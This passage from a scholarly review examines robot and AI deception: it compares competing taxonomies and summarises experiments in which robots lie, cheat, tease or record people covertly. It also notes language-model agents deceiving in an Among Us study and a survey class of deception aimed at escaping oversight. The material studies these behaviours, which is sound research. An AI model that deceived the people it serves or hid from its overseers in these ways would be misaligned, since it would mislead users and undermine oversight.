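Some of this disagreement might disappear if researchers applied several taxonomies to the same behaviour. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) comes close, though it uses older schemes than Danaher's and its agents are not physical robots. In the study, vision-language models, which process images as well as text, play a version of *Among Us* in the three-dimensional world of *Minecraft*. Two of the eight players are imposters, who try to kill the others without getting caught. The other six are crewmates, who carry out tasks and hold meetings to vote out suspects.

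Two of the researchers independently read the logs of 48 matches and listed the imposters' deceptive acts. One found 23 types and the other 28, and the team combined them into a single list of 23. It includes pretending to do a task, checking for witnesses before a kill and inventing an alibi. The team then labelled each type under three taxonomies:

- Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne's scheme for deception in primates, which includes concealment, distraction and creating a false image
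- Whaley's six tactics
- Buller and Burgoon's categories for speech, which are falsification, concealment and equivocation

Ahn and colleagues report good agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.792 between the two researchers and 0.709 between the human annotations and those of the language model that labelled most of the later matches. These figures measure how consistently the annotators found the same acts at the same points in a match, but the study gives no figure for agreement between the three taxonomies.

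In the published labels for the 12 types of spoken deception, each of Buller and Burgoon's categories corresponds to a single category in Whaley's scheme. All eight falsifications are inventing, both equivocations are repackaging, and both concealments are dazzling. But the same team assigned all the labels and used Buller and Burgoon's categories to group the spoken acts, so the match is only weak evidence that the two schemes are equivalent. Buller and Burgoon's categories do not apply to the 11 types that involve movement or other actions.

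The primate scheme fits Whaley's less neatly. Seven types have either "concealment" or "false image" as their only primate label. The two schemes agree on five of them, pairing concealment with a tactic for hiding the real or a false image with a tactic for showing the false. The other two, pretending to do a task and using phrases such as "trust me", are false images in the primate scheme, but the researchers class them as repackaging, which Whaley considers a way of hiding the real. Either label is reasonable, because an imposter at a fake task shows an innocent activity and hides a murderous one.

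Some of Ahn and colleagues' labels are harder to defend. They label an imposter who finds a body and does not report it as decoying, although the imposter has shown nobody anything. The example answer in their instructions to the labelling model also puts a code from the primate scheme in the field for Whaley's scheme.

A doctoral student outside the team later read five of the matches and drew up a separate list of 16 categories. Eight of the 23 types matched one of the student's categories exactly, seven fell under broader categories, four overlapped in part and four had no counterpart. People who study the same behaviour can therefore identify many of the same acts without a shared taxonomy. Identifying them was easier here than it would be with most robots, because the rules of the game give imposters an obvious reason to deceive and the agents' logs record the purpose of many of their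 actions.

### A greeting and a hidden camera

Two cases show what the classifications disagree about. In the first, a care robot tells a woman it is glad to see her. It has no feelings, its designers want her to enjoy its company, and she knows it is a machine. In the second, a companion robot turns its head away and its user thinks it has stopped watching, while another camera records the user for a company's marketing department.

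| Scheme | "I'm glad to see you" | Head turned away, camera recording |
|---|---|---|
| Shim and Arkin | Human mark, other-oriented, behavioural | Human mark, behavioural; self-oriented only if the company's gain counts as the robot's |
| Danaher | Superficial state; usually not really deception | Hidden state deception, and a betrayal |
| Sætra | Partial deception, if she responds as though it were alive | Deception, but a conscious mistake about a camera is neither full nor partial |
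| Matthias | Deception | Not covered, unless the head also suggests an ability it lacks |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Deception | Deception, because the user has a false belief |
| Damiano and Dumouchel | Not deception, if the greeting helps the two interact | Can be deception |
| Esposito and colleagues | Robot's state; human mark, other-oriented, behavioural; showing the false | Robot's state; human mark, behavioural; hiding the real; self-oriented on the same condition as above |
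| Babel and colleagues | Level 3, or Level 1 if the robot corrects itself | Level 1 or 2, with or without the camera |
| Whiten and Byrne | False image | Concealment |
| Whaley | Inventing | Masking or repackaging |
| Buller and Burgoon | Falsification | No label, because the robot says nothing |

Many of the differences in the table are not disagreements. The greeting can be other-oriented, superficial and a false image at once, because those labels describe who benefits, what the signal is about and how it works. There is little dispute that the hidden camera involves deception. Matthias's test and the 2026 levels miss it only because they cover abilities a robot pretends to have, not ones it conceals.

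The dispute over the greeting is real and partly factual. Damiano and Dumouchel say that people can respond to such cues without believing anything false, while the Sharkeys worry about the false beliefs that robots create. Researchers could investigate this by asking people what they think the robot feels and watching how they treat it. It is harder to establish whether a robot could ever be glad. The Sharkeys say that robots have no subjective experience, whereas Danaher argues only about what evidence people should use to judge this.

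Suppose interviews showed that the woman knows the robot feels nothing but still brightens when it greets her. Sætra would call this partial deception, while Sorell and Draper would say no deception had taken place. They could agree on every fact about her and the robot, so their disagreement would be about what "deception" means.

People who define deception the same way can still disagree about how much it matters. Sharkey and Sharkey do not condemn every deceptive robot, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that deception can be neutral or even positive. Sætra, by contrast, thinks that even kind lies have a downside. If someone always tells his partner that an outfit looks good, she can't rely on his opinion of her outfits. Similarly, if a robot acts glad to see everyone, people can't tell from its greeting whether they are welcome.

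For the hidden camera, the moral dispute is mostly about who benefits and what they want. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos a woman through letters that another man presents as his own. Danaher thinks a company gathering marketing data could hardly appeal to the greater good, but a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might have a better case. The robot would turn its head away in the same way for both, and Danaher would call both cases hidden state deception.

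## What do experiments with people show, and can they be compared?

Whether a friendly robot deceives people depends partly on what they come to believe, which researchers can test. In their 2025 review, Esposito and colleagues looked for experiments in which a robot misled people on purpose and researchers measured the effect on them. They found 439 records, screened the 291 that remained after removing duplicates, and kept 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023. They did not attempt a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results into one estimate, because the studies measured such different outcomes.

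The review includes only studies whose authors called the robot's behaviour deceptive. An experiment with a robot that displays feelings could therefore be included if its authors called the display deceptive, but not if they only called the robot "expressive". Esposito and colleagues say this kept the scope precise, but admit that it may have excluded relevant work on humanlike behaviour.

The review counts 2,663 participants, although the samples in its table add up to 2,834. The difference, 171, equals two of the three samples listed for Dragan's motion studies combined. How the participants are distributed across studies matters more than the total. One study by Andres Rosero, on whether a robot's explanations reduce the blame it receives, had 1,565 participants, and the review lists no statistical tests for it. Half of the 16 studies had fewer than 50 participants.

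### Seven ways to measure trust

Eight of the studies measured trust, using measures that Esposito and colleagues sort into seven groups. One is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that scores qualities such as reliability and benevolence separately.

| What stood for trust | What the robot did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MDMT questionnaire | Justified its decisions by claiming to want things | Justifications reduced the loss of moral trust |
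| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, another questionnaire | Gave drivers a false warning about police | Trust fell |
| Tokens given to the robot in a trust game; ratings of trustworthiness | Denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner | Fewer tokens, lower ratings |
| Acceptance of the robot's suggestions; ratings of its reliability and of faith in its abilities | Suggested wrong cards in a memory game | Lower ratings; wrong suggestions went with less willingness to accept later ones |
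| Credibility: expertise, trustworthiness, goodwill and sociability | Claimed feelings or preferences while coaching exercise | Higher expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill than for a robot that did not socialise |
| Ratings of honesty and reliability | Announced false winners in a game | Depended on whether the honest or the deceptive game came first |
| Unspecified questions (two studies) | Moved in a misleading way | Trust fell |

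These measures reflect different judgements. Someone who gives a robot fewer tokens may expect it to treat them unfairly, while someone who ignores its card suggestions may only think it plays badly. The memory game cannot separate these judgements, because a robot with poor software could have made the same wrong suggestions. Players also had little reason to suspect a lie, since the suggestions benefited neither them nor the robot. The memory game result may therefore show how people respond to an unreliable robot, deceptive or not.

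### Noticed and unnoticed deception

Researchers also disagree about whether people should notice the deception. In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (2011), Terada and Ito used Darumasan ga Koronda, a Japanese children's game in which players creep up on someone who keeps turning round. Their robot moved more slowly than it could, then suddenly sped up. They first published on the idea in 2010, in a study with 20 participants. According to Esposito and colleagues, the trick made people feel more outwitted and made the robot's movement seem less predictable.

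Terada and Ito wanted to know whether people would treat a robot as having intentions, and they considered feeling deceived a strong sign of this. In *HAI for Deceiving People* (2011), a paper on human-agent interaction, they describe deception as behaviour that people notice is unexpected and cannot understand without attributing intentions, so an unnoticed trick would not qualify. Their robot gave people a false belief about its top speed, but the rating of how outwitted they felt measured their reaction to discovering that the belief was false.

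In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors against 73 university students. The game lasted 20 rounds, according to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In the control condition Nico played fairly. In the "verbal cheat" condition it misreported what had happened in three rounds, and in the "action cheat" condition it changed its hand gesture after seeing the student's.

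Students usually thought the change of gesture was deliberate. They described it with more active verbs, as something the robot did because it wanted to win. They more often explained the false announcements as a mistake or a design fault. Both kinds of cheating made the game more engaging than fair play, but the change of gesture also led students to judge the robot's character more harshly.

Nico probably did not deceive these students in the philosophers' sense. A student who watches the robot switch from paper to scissors knows what has happened. The false announcements come closer to deception, but the students could check them by looking at the two hands in front of them. The experiment gives good evidence about open cheating but much less about false belief.

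In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (2011), Vazquez, May and colleagues wanted the deception to go unnoticed. Their robot refereed a version of whack-a-mole in which players compete to react fastest. When several players responded within half a second of one another, or within one second in another version, the robot could award the round to whoever had lost most often. The players had reason to believe the false result because they assumed the robot could judge such small differences better than they could.

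The researchers hoped that evening out the wins would make people play longer and with more interest, but motivation and the game's appeal did not differ significantly between honest and balanced play. With 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Many players could not tell which mode was which. Those who went from honest to balanced play became more suspicious, and the more suspicious players tended to think the robot was malfunctioning.

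When the researchers explained what the robot had done, some players liked the idea, especially those who thought their own reactions were slow. Others lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair. Players were more willing to accept lying from this robot than from robots in general, so answers to broad questions about robot honesty may not predict how people judge a particular lie.

In their review, Esposito and colleagues list eight studies that measured whether people perceived deception. A high score can mean that a trick succeeded or that it failed, so averaging scores across studies would mix the two. Terada and Ito's experiment needed some people to feel outwitted, but the referee's deception could work only if some people missed it. In a study by Birgit Endrass and colleagues (2014), 96 people judged a robot's smiles, some of them designed to look fake. They rated lopsided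 smiles as less happy, which Esposito and colleagues count as perceiving deception.

### A false police warning

Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a spoken lie about the world. In a driving simulation, a robotic assistant warned people about police who were not there. Afterwards the drivers learned that the warning was false, and the researchers measured how their trust had changed. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online.

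The robot's warning about police seems to have made drivers more likely to keep to the speed limit, although the paper's wording, taken literally, means the opposite. Esposito and colleagues write that 45 percent of the in-person drivers and 31 percent of the online drivers "complied with speeding requests", while only 11 percent exceeded the limit in a baseline study without the robot. Georgia Tech's announcement of the research, however, describes the 45 percent as drivers who did not speed. The baseline makes sense on that reading too, because the share of drivers who kept to the limit would rise from 11 percent without the robot to 31 percent online with its warning.

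Esposito and colleagues suggest that the robot may have had more authority in person than online, but the samples are too small to support this. The 45 percent represents nine of 20 people, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two groups about one time in five.

Trust fell whatever the robot said after lying. Drivers heard either no apology, a basic apology, an emotional one, one that explained the reason for the lie, or a bare "sorry" that did not admit to lying. Esposito and colleagues write that in the online experiment, the bare apology left trust significantly lower than the other responses did. Their table, however, lists the *change* in trust as lower, which would mean a smaller loss. Georgia Tech's announcement supports the table, reporting that the bare apology repaired trust best.

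A driver who hears only "sorry" can still think the robot made an error, as many of Nico's opponents did when it announced a wrong result. If this explains the finding, the bare apology worked because it kept the lie hidden. That would be a poor reason to recommend it if the goal is for people to trust only robots that deserve it.

The difference between apologies appeared only online. If the researchers divided people evenly among the five responses, each group had about 68 people online but only four in person, too few to show much about which apology works.

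A robot might also limit the damage by showing signs that it is lying. In *RoboLeaks* (2025), Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose a robot that lies to help students in a problem-solving game while showing signs of deception that seem involuntary, like the extra blinking or fidgeting people may show when they lie. The researchers want to know whether such signs make the robot seem more human and help preserve trust.

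One difficulty with the proposal is that human signs of lying are unreliable. Esposito and her co-authors cite work by the deception researcher Timothy Levine, who found only higher vocal pitch and wider pupils particularly dependable, with effects that shrink over time. Another is that nervous blinking would itself be a false signal, because the robot has no nervousness to reveal. A student who correctly concluded that the robot was lying might also wrongly conclude that it felt guilty. Danaher would class the blinking as superficial state deception.

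### Three kinds of deception in three stories

Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Analysis of Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, tested Danaher's three kinds of deception on 498 people. Each person read one short story and then said how deceptive the robot was, whether they approved of its behaviour, whether anything could justify it and whether anyone else was responsible.

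In the story about external state deception, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In the one about hidden state deception, a cleaning robot films a visitor who does not know it is recording. In the one about superficial state deception, a shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture, so a person asks someone else to take over.

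Participants considered the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least. They rated the other two robots about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the lie about the husband. Many defended the care robot because it spared the woman distress. Most said nothing could justify the secret filming, though a few suggested security as a possible reason. About half of those who read about the false pain called it unjustifiable. People often blamed developers or owners, particularly for the hidden camera.

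George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025) describes the participants as ranking the scenarios. Each person read only one scenario, so the ranking comes from comparing three groups of about 166 people each.

The results fit Danaher's harsh view of hidden state deception better than his lenient view of superficial state deception. But the experiment used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. The care robot lies to comfort the person it deceives, the cleaning robot invades someone's privacy, and the shop robot leaves its work to somebody else. Participants may have been judging who gained and who lost, which is closer to Shim and Arkin's distinction between self-oriented and other-oriented deception than to Danaher's.

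To separate these explanations, researchers would need several stories for each kind of deception. For example, a care robot might conceal a camera that detects falls, and a shop robot might lie about the stock to make a sale. If people preferred the hidden camera to the lie, the purpose of the deception would matter more to them than what the signal was about.

The reader also knows about the camera from the start, while the visitor in the story thinks she is alone with a cleaning machine. The answers therefore show what bystanders approve of, and someone who discovered such a camera in a friend's house might react quite differently. Rosero describes the study as a baseline for later experiments with real or simulated encounters.

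### A robot that won't hand over the ice cream

Participants in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* did interact with the deceptive machine, a robot arm that held a cone-shaped object at the end of a 55 cm rod and tracked each person's hand. The robot either handed over the cone directly or first performed five tricks, such as bouncing the cone from side to side or swinging it away in a large arc as the person was about to grasp it. Every participant experienced both handovers, in random order, and nobody knew beforehand that the study involved deception. The researchers recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure.

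Participants found the teasing handover more pleasant, more engaging and more challenging, but they felt less competent and less safe. On the MDMT, scores for reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence fell, while the score for the robot's competence rose. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing that deception increases trust or reduces it, depending on which score is used, so "trust" is too broad a heading for these results.

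The drop in reliability was a much stronger effect than the rise in competence. Their effect sizes were 0.50 and 0.06, on a scale where 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The rise in competence was significant across all participants, but not within any of the three groups that experienced short, medium or long teasing.

Some of the tricks involve little deception. Twisting the cone away from an approaching hand makes the cone hard to catch, but does not obviously make anyone believe something false. Participants did rate the teasing handover as much more deceptive than the direct one. However, the experiment did not include a robot that openly announced a game of catch, and such a robot might also have seemed fun, skilful and unreliable.

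The researchers also asked how much people would pay for an ice cream served by the robot. The group with the longest teasing offered an average of $9.87 after the teasing and $4.59 after the direct handover. However, the direct handover was the same for all three groups, and their average offers for it ranged from $4.51 to $8.06. Because of this variation, the apparent premium for long teasing needs another test, and the researchers also recommend caution about it.

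### Does deception raise or lower trust?

Two studies in the review seem to have opposite results. Luc Wijnen, Joost Coenen and Beata Grzyb (2017) had a robot deny its own mistake and blame the person working with it. According to Esposito and colleagues, the 14 participants gave the robot fewer tokens in a trust game and rated it less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible.

Katie Winkle and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that encouraged people to exercise. One version claimed to be excited about working with them. Another claimed to share their preferences, such as exercising alone or with others. A control version did not socialise. The 121 people who compared the robots gave both sociable versions higher ratings for expertise, goodwill and trustworthiness than the control. People also did more voluntary exercise repetitions with a sociable robot.

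The difference in measures explains some of the conflict. Handing over tokens is a decision with something at stake, while Winkle's credibility scale measures opinions. But it cannot explain all of the conflict, because participants in both studies also rated trustworthiness directly, and those ratings moved in opposite directions.

Differences between the participants are a weaker explanation. Wijnen's participants were aged 18 to 30, and there were too few of them to be sure how large the drop was. Nothing in the review suggests that young adults would resent a robot's friendliness or that Winkle's participants would welcome false blame.

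The findings probably conflict mostly because the studies involved different kinds of deception. The economists Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, whose scheme appears in *RoboLeaks*, sort lies by who gains and who loses. Blaming a partner is a "selfish black lie", which helps the liar at the other person's expense. Encouraging someone to exercise is closer to a white lie. Wijnen's participants could also have known that the accusation was false. In Winkle's study, most people thought the robot was either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive, and those who saw no deception often said that it was only a machine.

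The experiments also use different comparison conditions. Winkle's control robot made no false claims, but it also didn't converse, so people may have trusted the sociable robots more simply because they were friendly. A robot could be friendly without pretending to have feelings, for example by saying that many people find it easier to exercise with company. If people trusted that robot just as much, it would suggest that conversation, rather than deception, raised trust in Winkle's experiment.

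The two studies can therefore both be right, since a robot can lose trust by blaming someone for its own mistake and gain trust by sounding interested in someone's exercises. Neither study shows how people who liked the exercise robot would react if they later felt that it had fooled them.

### Results that recur, and their limits

Several studies found that openly deceptive or evasive robots can be entertaining. Nico's cheating and the ice cream robot's teasing both increased engagement. In two other experiments in the review, with 78 and 60 people, misleading movements made a robot more amusing or entertaining. The agreement between these results is fairly convincing because the robots and tasks were so different. Most players missed the referee's deception, which did not make the game more motivating, so people may need to notice deception to enjoy it.

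The same open tricks can make a robot seem more purposeful. People thought Nico wanted to win when it changed its hand, and players in the 78-person experiment were more likely to say this of a robot that made misleading movements. When a robot says something false, people seem more inclined to suspect a fault. Designers cannot assume that users will recognise a spoken lie as a lie, even after users learn that the statement was wrong.

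Some evidence suggests that robot deception changes behaviour, but it varies with the task. The false police warning apparently persuaded some drivers not to speed. Byeong June Moon and colleagues (2021) tested 48 people with a robot that said, in a cheerful or sad voice, that it was or was not okay. The voice did not always match the words. A sad voice reduced donations to the robot, while words that aroused empathy increased them. Esposito and colleagues say in their conclusions that exaggerated praise increased effort or persistence. Shim and Arkin's experiment with false praise does not support this, since its participants reported less effort.

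Games make deception look more beneficial than it might be elsewhere, because players expect tricks and losing has few consequences. In the ice cream study, even harmless teasing substantially lowered people's sense of safety, whether or not they managed to take the cone. People would be much less likely to approve of a hospital robot that withheld a patient's medicine in the same playful way.

Some of the reassuring results are weak because the samples were small. A before-and-after comparison of 14 people will usually detect only a large change, about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Anouk van Maris and colleagues studied older adults' attachment to a robot that displayed emotions, in two papers that each report 14 participants. Esposito and colleagues summarise the papers as finding no significant change in attachment over time. Attachment was low for most people, but a few were highly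 attached at the beginning and remained so. Critics of companion robots worry most about those few, and a group average gives little information about them.

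## Why is there still no shared framework?

Researchers admit that they lack a common account of deception. Sarkadi (2020) wrote in *Call for Papers 1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI at ECAI20* that "there is no dominant theory of deception". Six years later, in ISPR's *Call* (2026) for a workshop on ethical deception in HRI, the organisers acknowledged a "lack of scholarly consensus on its definition". Researchers say much less about why the gap has lasted, so most explanations have to be inferred from who wrote what, whom they cited and what they left out.

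### A few specialists and many visitors

Robot deception may still lack a shared definition because few groups worked on the subject for long. In 2018 Arkin listed four successful demonstrations of robot deception, all from his own laboratory. He acknowledged one Navy grant and thanked three collaborators, Wagner, Shim and Davis. In its recommendations on deception by systems that display emotion, the engineers' association IEEE listed three papers for further reading, all by Shim and Arkin.

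The 16 experiments with people that Esposito and colleagues reviewed came from eight countries and had 15 lead authors, with only Anouk van Maris leading two. A team that runs a single experiment has little reason to settle a definition for everyone else, because it only needs a behaviour that its own participants might find deceptive.

This explanation is an inference from bylines and acknowledgements. Arkin says only that robot deception had attracted far less concern than other dangers of AI. The explanation is also incomplete, because a field with one dominant laboratory should find it easier to standardise. Shim and Arkin's taxonomy did become well known, but other researchers still wanted something different. Esposito and colleagues built on it, and Babel and colleagues cite it to explain why they depart from it.

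### Literatures that meet in the references

Esposito and colleagues excluded deception between robots because it shows nothing about human responses. They also excluded path planning, because it concerns a robot's technical ability to move around, and adversarial settings where no person takes part. Those are sound reasons in a review of effects on people, but they rule out the hide-and-seek trials, the evolved foraging robots and Masters and Sardina's planner, along with most of the formal definitions and nearly all the work that involves an enemy.

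Search terms can widen the split. Esposito and colleagues searched for "deception" with "robot" or "robotic", but planning researchers often write about privacy or legibility instead. A study in which 69 people tried to guess a software agent's destination produced evidence about human belief, but the agent was not a robot.

Some authors have given a version of this explanation. Sarkadi wrote that researchers study the components of deception separately and sometimes reach contradictory conclusions about them. In *Defining deception in structural causal games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) found definitions in game theory and in symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit logical statements, but "no overarching theory of deception for learning agents in games". Neither work was specifically about robots.

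Researchers do cite work from other fields, though. The references in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* include Buller and Burgoon on conversation, Bond and Robinson on evolution, Shim and Arkin's taxonomy, Dragan's work with a robot arm, and several papers on pursuit games. Military agencies have also funded research on both adversarial and social deception. The Office of Naval Research paid for robots that hide from enemies, and according to the workshop page *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supports Alessandra and Silvia Rossi, who study robots that tell people white lies.

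Researchers can cite different definitions of deception without choosing between them, which is easier than reconciling them. For example, Bond and Robinson require the communicator to benefit but not to deceive knowingly, while Buller and Burgoon require the sender to deceive knowingly but not to benefit.

Attempts to combine the literatures can also create new disagreements. Esposito and colleagues report comparisons that match Dragan's three deceptive paths with Bell and Whaley's tactics: exaggerating with decoying, switching with dazzling, and the ambiguous path with masking. The last match is doubtful because someone watching a robot drive up the middle can see it but cannot tell where it is going, which sounds more like dazzling.

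### Different questions

Engineers ask how to mislead the target, psychologists ask what the target believes, and ethicists ask who is wronged, so each may need a different taxonomy. *Knowledge Isn't Power* comes close to this explanation when it describes Shim and Arkin's taxonomy as descriptive and Danaher's as an attempt at an ethical hierarchy.

Babel and colleagues make a related complaint that researchers misuse terms such as agency, selfhood and deception, use them interchangeably or define them differently from field to field. They built a practical framework rather than join that debate. Their framework does not separate a robot's appearance from its behaviour, because it is meant for designers who want to know how human a robot seems and have to judge both together. But Shim was programming a NAO robot's gestures and its distance from a person, and needed to treat each element separately.

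Other accounts that Babel and colleagues cite also reflect their authors' concerns. Tarsney focuses on the user's judgement, counting an AI system as deceptive when it leads users away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse. Wu, writing about artificial companions, attributes deception to three factors: deceptive design features, a user who comes to accept a false state of the world, and that user's vulnerability. Information about vulnerability would be useful to a clinician but doesn't belong in a formula for steering a robot arm.

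People who ask the same question often disagree, so different questions are only part of the explanation. Sorell and Draper and the Sharkeys all ask whether Paro wrongs older people, but they disagree about whether it deceives them. Ward's definition and Masters and Sardina's both come from computer science, but only Ward's requires intention. Game theorists also have several models to choose from. In a "deception game", the deceiver distorts a signal, and the best strategy leaves the target with no information. Hypergame theory instead describes players who may be wrong about which game they are playing.

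Researchers ask different questions about robot deception, which explains why there are so many taxonomies better than it explains why definitions conflict. A robot can have one label for its method and another for the harm it does without contradiction, but it is contradictory to say that it both deceives and doesn't deceive someone in the same sense.

### Can a robot deceive at all?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot is itself a deceiver or only its developers' instrument, as Esposito and colleagues hold. The 2026 workshop's topics included the "deception objection debate", on whether expressive robots are deceptive. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI deception* describes a similar "ongoing philosophical controversy" about how to conceptualise deception by language models and whether it is genuine. These sources confirm that the dispute exists, but the idea that it has prevented a shared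 framework is an inference.

Many researchers have worked around the lack of a shared framework. In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff drops the requirement for theory of mind and then the one for intention, so that today's agents can count as deceivers if they hide resources or give false information to achieve a goal. Esposito and colleagues argue that robots cannot deceive, yet they classify some of the robots' statements as self-oriented lies, meaning lies that benefit the robot.

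The dispute does matter when a taxonomy classifies deception by who benefits. Esposito and colleagues could not classify the wrong suggestions in the memory game or the false police warning as either self-oriented or other-oriented. They called both lies neutral because neither the robot nor the person gained. But if a robot is its makers' instrument, the obvious beneficiaries were the researchers, who wanted to measure trust, and Shim and Arkin's scheme has no category for lies that benefit them.

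Whether the liar is the robot or its programmer matters much less when deciding if someone was misled. A driver who slows down for imaginary police has the same false belief either way.

### No common task

The lack of a common measure affected both Wagner and Arkin's experiments, which had no control, and the 2025 review, which had no meta-analysis. The German robotics laboratory RRLab (2025) announced a workshop that invited papers on how to assess when and how people feel deceived by robots. Researchers have repeatedly said that a measure is missing, but the claim that this keeps a framework from forming is an inference. The lack of a framework may instead explain the lack of a measure, because researchers have to decide whether success means a false belief, uncertainty or a particular action before they can choose how to measure it.

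Experiments on misleading movement come closest to a shared task. Several teams have tested robots that appear to head for one target and then go to another. Esposito and colleagues report that Ayub and colleagues (2021) found dynamic strategies, which change during an interaction, more effective than static ones. De Oliveira and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference between dynamic and static paths in how well people recognised the deception. These results are compatible because the two teams used different measures on similar tasks. Ayub's team measured how far people were fooled, while De Oliveira's measured whether they noticed.

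Software agents already have a competition. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) invited entrants to build an agent that "tries to mislead the opponent" in a two-party negotiation. A competition can rank entries by results without requiring entrants to agree on a definition. If the agents also play against one another, no designer can choose an opponent that is easy to mislead.

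Roboticists could try something similar with hide-and-seek, with different laboratories supplying the hiders and the seekers. This would make success rates easier to interpret, but the task would favour some kinds of deception over others. Ahn and colleagues used Whiten and Byrne's scheme for primate deception to classify the behaviour of agents playing *Among Us*. One category in the scheme is the social tool, in which a deceiver exploits a group procedure. An imposter might call an emergency meeting to disrupt the other players, or report a body to appear innocent. Two robots playing hide-and-seek have no group procedures to exploit, so researchers who adopted the game as their standard test could overlook this category.

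### Are working definitions enough?

Several researchers have made progress without a shared definition. Arkin, for example, built his robots with a borrowed one.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues defend this approach more explicitly. They survey systems from Meta's CICERO, built for a competitive game, to large language models, and define deception as systematically causing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". They are more interested in behaviour than in philosophy, and argue that debating definitions is little comfort if AI systems are spreading false beliefs.

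Their definition works fairly well on robots, and researchers could start using it now despite its gaps. It includes the care robot's false praise, because comforting a patient is an outcome other than the truth, and it excludes the broken sensor, which has no goal. It also covers the double bluff with true tracks, which Wagner and Arkin's definition left out. It is less clear whether it covers a seeker robot that only calculates probabilities, and it would exclude an ambiguous path that leaves an observer uncertain.

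Working definitions are less satisfactory when rules depend on them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a way to classify research on deception that must give the same result for different evaluators. Its definition must therefore be precise enough to decide individual cases, work without access to mental states and stay the same across research areas. The paper adopts Ward's definition, partly because an evaluator can check whether a system meets it by changing the system's inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes. The classification excludes persuasion, but the HRI workshop of the same year covered "deceptive and persuasive behaviours" together, so even two groups concerned with ethics defined the scope of their subject differently.

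A single definition could also hide real differences between kinds of deception. One broad enough to cover camouflage, false praise and feints might explain little about any of them.

General surveys of AI have this problem. Masters and colleagues attempted a general account of deception across AI in 2021. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), divides the subject into three overlapping classes:

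- *Behavioural-signalling deception* misleads people directly through language, actions or other outputs.
- *Internal process deception* distorts or conceals a model's reasoning.
- *Goal-environment deception* manipulates the surroundings or other agents to escape oversight and pursue unauthorised objectives.

These classes suit a company worried about what its own model may be hiding, but they are less useful for robots. Muddy tracks, a happy gesture after a wrong answer and a swing of a robot arm would all fall into the first class, at least when the target is a person. The hiding robot also manipulates its surroundings, but its owners authorised it to do so. The survey sorts deception by how hard it is to detect and how closely someone is watching, whereas a military designer or a carer would first want to know who is being deceived and why.

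There is therefore a good case for using several definitions, provided that authors say which one they use. Two laboratories can compare results without sharing a definition, but each needs to know whether the other counted uncertainty as successful deception.

### How HRI researchers untangled "autonomy"

Robotics has had similar trouble with other words, including "autonomy". *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) examined how researchers used that word.

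A review of autonomy in human-robot interaction (HRI) began with philosophy, psychology, law and medicine, where it found two main ideas of human autonomy: self-determination and independence from outside control. It then searched four leading HRI conferences and journals for "auton*" in titles, abstracts and keywords, up to July 2023. Excluding 262 short publications, such as videos and extended abstracts, left 500 papers.

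Four researchers annotated 40 of these papers, ten from each venue, until they agreed on a procedure and categories. One researcher then annotated each remaining paper and consulted the others about ambiguous cases. Of all the papers, 98 stated a definition of autonomy, 137 implied one, and 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The remaining 27 mentioned autonomy only when summarising other work or discussing people.

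The team sorted the 235 stated or implied definitions into six forms. The counts for the forms add up to more than 235 because a paper could use more than one.

| Form of autonomy | What it measures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot both take an intentional part | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot takes cognitive action, such as making decisions | 34 |
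| Non-deterministic | How much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action, such as moving freely | 4 |
| Intentional | How far the robot directs its own behaviour towards a goal it represents | 3 |

The exercise helped explain why one study had found that more autonomy increased trust in a robot and another had found the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because the first seems to have measured how little people intervened and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. Studies of a blame-shifting robot and a friendly exercise coach conflict in a similar way on deception and trust.

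The autonomy study also suggests that a common definition would not solve everything. About three quarters of the papers that defined autonomy used the operational sense, so HRI already had something close to a standard. Researchers still confused different senses of the word, partly because almost half of the papers used it without defining it.

Much of the method would transfer to deception. Esposito and colleagues recorded each study's research question, participants, robot behaviour, measures and results, but not how its authors defined deception. A new review could record whether each paper's definition requires a false belief, intention, a benefit to the deceiver or success. It would need to search for more than "decept*", adding terms such as lying, cheating, misleading, legibility and obfuscation. It would also need to include venues for planning, control theory and military research,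 because a search limited to HRI would repeat the existing split.

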